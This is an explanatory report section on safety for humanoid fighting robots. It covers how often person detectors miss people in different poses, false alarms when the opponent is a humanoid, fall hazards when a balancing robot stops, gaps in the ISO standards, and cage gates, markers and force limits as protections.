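### Whom detectors miss

The best recent figures come from research on self-driving cars. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. The rate varied enormously with the detector and the threshold, as these three show:

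| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |

Cascade R-CNN and F2DNet were trained specifically on pedestrians, while YOLOv12-X is a general-purpose detector. A threshold of 0 misses the fewest people because it accepts every guess, but it would presumably also stop a robot for many things that aren't people.

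These rates probably overstate how often a detector would miss somebody in full view a few metres from a robot, since many of the pedestrians were distant and some were little more than 60 pixels tall. The differences between groups are more useful. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people with a hidden hip, knee or ankle about 21 percentage points more often than people with that joint in view. The difference was 12 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 5 points for an eye, an ear or the nose. A technician repairing a fallen robot might well have their legs hidden behind it. At very close range, the bottom edge of the image could also cut off a person's legs, although Khoshkdahan and colleagues didn't test that.

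People standing still were also harder to detect. The miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with their legs straight and together, a pose that usually means they aren't walking, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms. A spectator standing still with their arms at their sides fits both descriptions. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back. They still missed all these groups more often when the researchers left out people who appeared smaller in the images.

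Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a finding that detectors miss children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. According to *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), that finding came from older kinds of detector, though another study found that neural networks such as early versions of YOLO also detected children less reliably than adults. If the ratio still holds, a detector that misses 5% of adults will miss about 7% of children.

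A technician working in the cage may be crouching or lying on the floor, but there don't seem to be comparable rates for people in those positions. In the street images, the detectors found people with bent knees more easily than people with straight legs. Most of the people with bent knees were probably walking, though, so this isn't evidence that a detector would find someone crouching.

### When the opponent looks like a person

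A person detector should rarely react to a robot dog, so it could run throughout a game of tag. A humanoid opponent is much harder, because a detector that classified it as a person would halt the bout. Even rare false alarms would be a nuisance. A detector that checked five frames a second and reacted to the opponent in 1% of them would raise about six in a two-minute round.

There seems to be no published measurement of how often standard person detectors detect humanoid robots as people. *HumanoidPose* (2026) describes about eight hours of real and simulated recordings of 13 kinds of humanoid. Researchers could run several person detectors on these recordings and note the confidence score that each robot receives.

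Raising the threshold until the detector stops classifying the opponent as a person would also make it miss more people. Suppose a humanoid usually scores 0.6. With YOLOv12-X, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 would remove most of the false alarms, but it would increase the share of people missed in the street images from 18.9% to 51.3%. With Cascade R-CNN, that share would rise only from 5.6% to 10.8%. However, a detector that gives people higher scores may also give humanoids higher scores, and it would then need an even higher threshold.

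A second detector, trained to recognize robots, might avoid this trade-off. *R2RI* (2026) explains that developers make robot detectors by fine-tuning general-purpose ones on pictures of robots. B-Human's *Robot Detection* describes one that a robot soccer team built to find other robots in colour images. The safety system could treat every upright body as a person unless the robot detector identified it as a robot. Most mistakes would then stop the bout unnecessarily, although the detector could still mistake a referee in body armour for a robot.

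B-Human also had to assemble a new set of training images, because the set used for its previous detector had not been saved. If this happened with a safety system, inspectors would be unable to check whether the training images had included, for example, people in armour.

The software may be able to detect an intruder by counting bodies, without telling people and robots apart. A bout has two fighters, so a camera outside the cage should never show more than two human-shaped bodies inside it. If a third appeared, the system could stop both robots. This would fail if the referee hid one of the robots from the camera, or stood so close to a robot that the detector drew a single box around both. Cameras on several sides would make both failures less likely. The limit would also need to be lowered after a robot left the cage, because otherwise a technician could enter without pushing the count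 above two.

A person detector could also sense heat instead of shape. *A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics* (2024) describes two ways of finding people near an industrial robot with a thermal sensor. One detected the person in all 1,057 frames with a person, but it also raised a false alarm in 44 of the 57 frames without one. The other raised only 11 false alarms but missed the person about 3% of the time. Combining them gave 16 false alarms and missed the person 1.6% of the time. The false-alarm rates are rough because so few frames had no person in them, and a boxing robot's hot motors might well raise them.

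### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely where it is, whereas a humanoid that loses power can fall over. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) and other members of a study group at the engineering association IEEE put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about

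√(3 × 9.8 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 metres per second

A limp robot would crumple and probably land more gently, but it could still trap a small child or a technician already on the floor.

Safety standards generally require that stopping a machine create no new hazard. While stopping, a humanoid may have to take another step or swing its arms to stay upright, and those movements can hit someone. Prather and Keller sketch a different kind of stop for when a person enters a zone around the robot. The robot puts both feet on the ground and holds almost still, in a pose that would make it fall away from the person if the power failed. The zone's radius could equal the robot's height, adjusted for the direction in which it is moving. They offer this as an illustration and don't recommend it as a rule.

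For an average humanoid, that radius is 1.63 metres. RoboStriker's effective striking distance is at most 1.2 metres, so a referee who stepped between two such fighters would be inside both zones. Each robot would then have to be ready to fall backwards, which would be dangerous for a technician standing behind it.

If only one robot stops when it detects a person, its opponent may keep punching and knock it onto that person. A detection by either robot should therefore stop both. A robot in the middle of a kick is standing on one leg and has to put its other foot down before it can hold still.

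In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said that no humanoid could yet safely share a space with people, and listed human detection among the problems still to solve. Wise complained that the industry lacked even a big red button to stop a robot. Wise also pointed out that warehouse robots stay safe mainly by not touching anything, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things. A boxing robot is the extreme case, since its purpose is to hit its opponent.

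### What safety standards cover

None of the main robot safety standards seems to fit a fight between humanoids in front of an audience. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) updated ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The part on robots doesn't apply where the public has access and doesn't cover hazards that arise because a robot can move around (ISO, 2025). ISO says the other part covers industrial applications and robot cells.

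ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is more likely to apply to a robot that performs for the public. According to ISO, a revision was in its final approval stage in June 2026 and will replace the 2014 edition. The testing company Intertek already calls it the 2026 standard in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. Prather and Keller note that for stability, the 2014 edition refers to wheelchair tests, which don't cover machines that balance themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed revision covers identifying hazards and assessing risks but sets no limits and proposes no test methods, which the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee regards as a problem.

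A third standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. According to the proposal posted by BSI, the British standards body, existing industrial standards don't address the hazards of such robots. The new standard had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. According to ISO, the draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by a person. Most of the fighting robots of 2026 would be outside its scope for both reasons. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

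Even a standard that did apply might not cover person detectors adequately. Industrial standards limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously per hour, which suits a switch that can wear out. But a detector can miss a kneeling technician while every component works as designed, and an hourly failure rate would not include that miss. Prather and Keller recommend borrowing from the car industry, where developers also analyse dangers that arise without any malfunction.

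Tests of how well legged robots walk are further along. In July, ISO (2026) published ISO 18646-5, which sets out test methods for their locomotion. These methods measure performance, so a good result wouldn't show that a robot is safe near people.

### Protection that needs no recognition

A locked gate protects people whatever they look like. Opening the gate of a fighting cage could automatically stop both robots, and the gate could stay locked until both were standing still or lying down. This would suit the repair stops in the URKL league. It would not protect a referee who was inside from the start, so an autonomous bout is safest with the referee outside. The cage also has to be strong enough to hold a falling robot, or spectators have to stand further away than the robot is tall.

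Some robots slow down for anything that comes near, so they don't have to recognize people. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced safety certification for an industrial arm that works without a fence at up to 10 metres per second. The arm adjusts its speed when its sensors detect a moving object within its range. In a boxing match, a system like this would react to the opponent all the time.

A rule that kept MAX at least 0.5 metres from everything could work in tag. MAX wins when it gets within 0.6 metres of the other robot, so the rule would change little except the pounce at the end. Prather and Keller describe a similar idea in an ISO report on robots in public areas, which calls for a minimum "shy distance" from uninvolved bystanders.

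**Force limits** don't suit boxing well. Prather and Keller explain that the existing limits, based on when contact starts to hurt, apply to robot arms that deliberately work with people and generally don't cover chance contact with bystanders. Nobody has worked out equivalent limits for humanoids. Global Times reported that at the Beijing games in August 2026, an effective strike earned one point and a knockdown earned six if the opponent got up in time. Gentle robots would therefore lose. Liu Yiliang of the Peking University team told the newspaper that even a robot that weighs as much as a person can hit hard because it is made largely of rigid materials. The fencing robot that played against people could use a limited arm because its game depended on positioning its bat, not on striking hard. A boxing robot could perhaps have a low default limit that rises only while the gate is locked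 and nobody is inside.

People could also wear transmitters that signal the robot not to hit them, but someone who forgot theirs would have no protection. Putting markers on the robots instead, and allowing punches only at a body that carries one, would be safer. If a marker fell off or its battery died, the bout would stop. A person standing directly in front of a marked robot would still be in danger, so the gate would still be needed.

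A rule proposed by China's industry ministry might make such markers common. It would require every humanoid to carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier and to identify itself as a robot while switched on, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The proposal is mainly about privacy and emotional dependence, and the article doesn't mention whether other machines could read the identification. If they could, a boxing robot could require that signal before punching. The signal would stop when a team switched off its fallen robot for repairs, so the other robot would have no permitted target where the technician was working.
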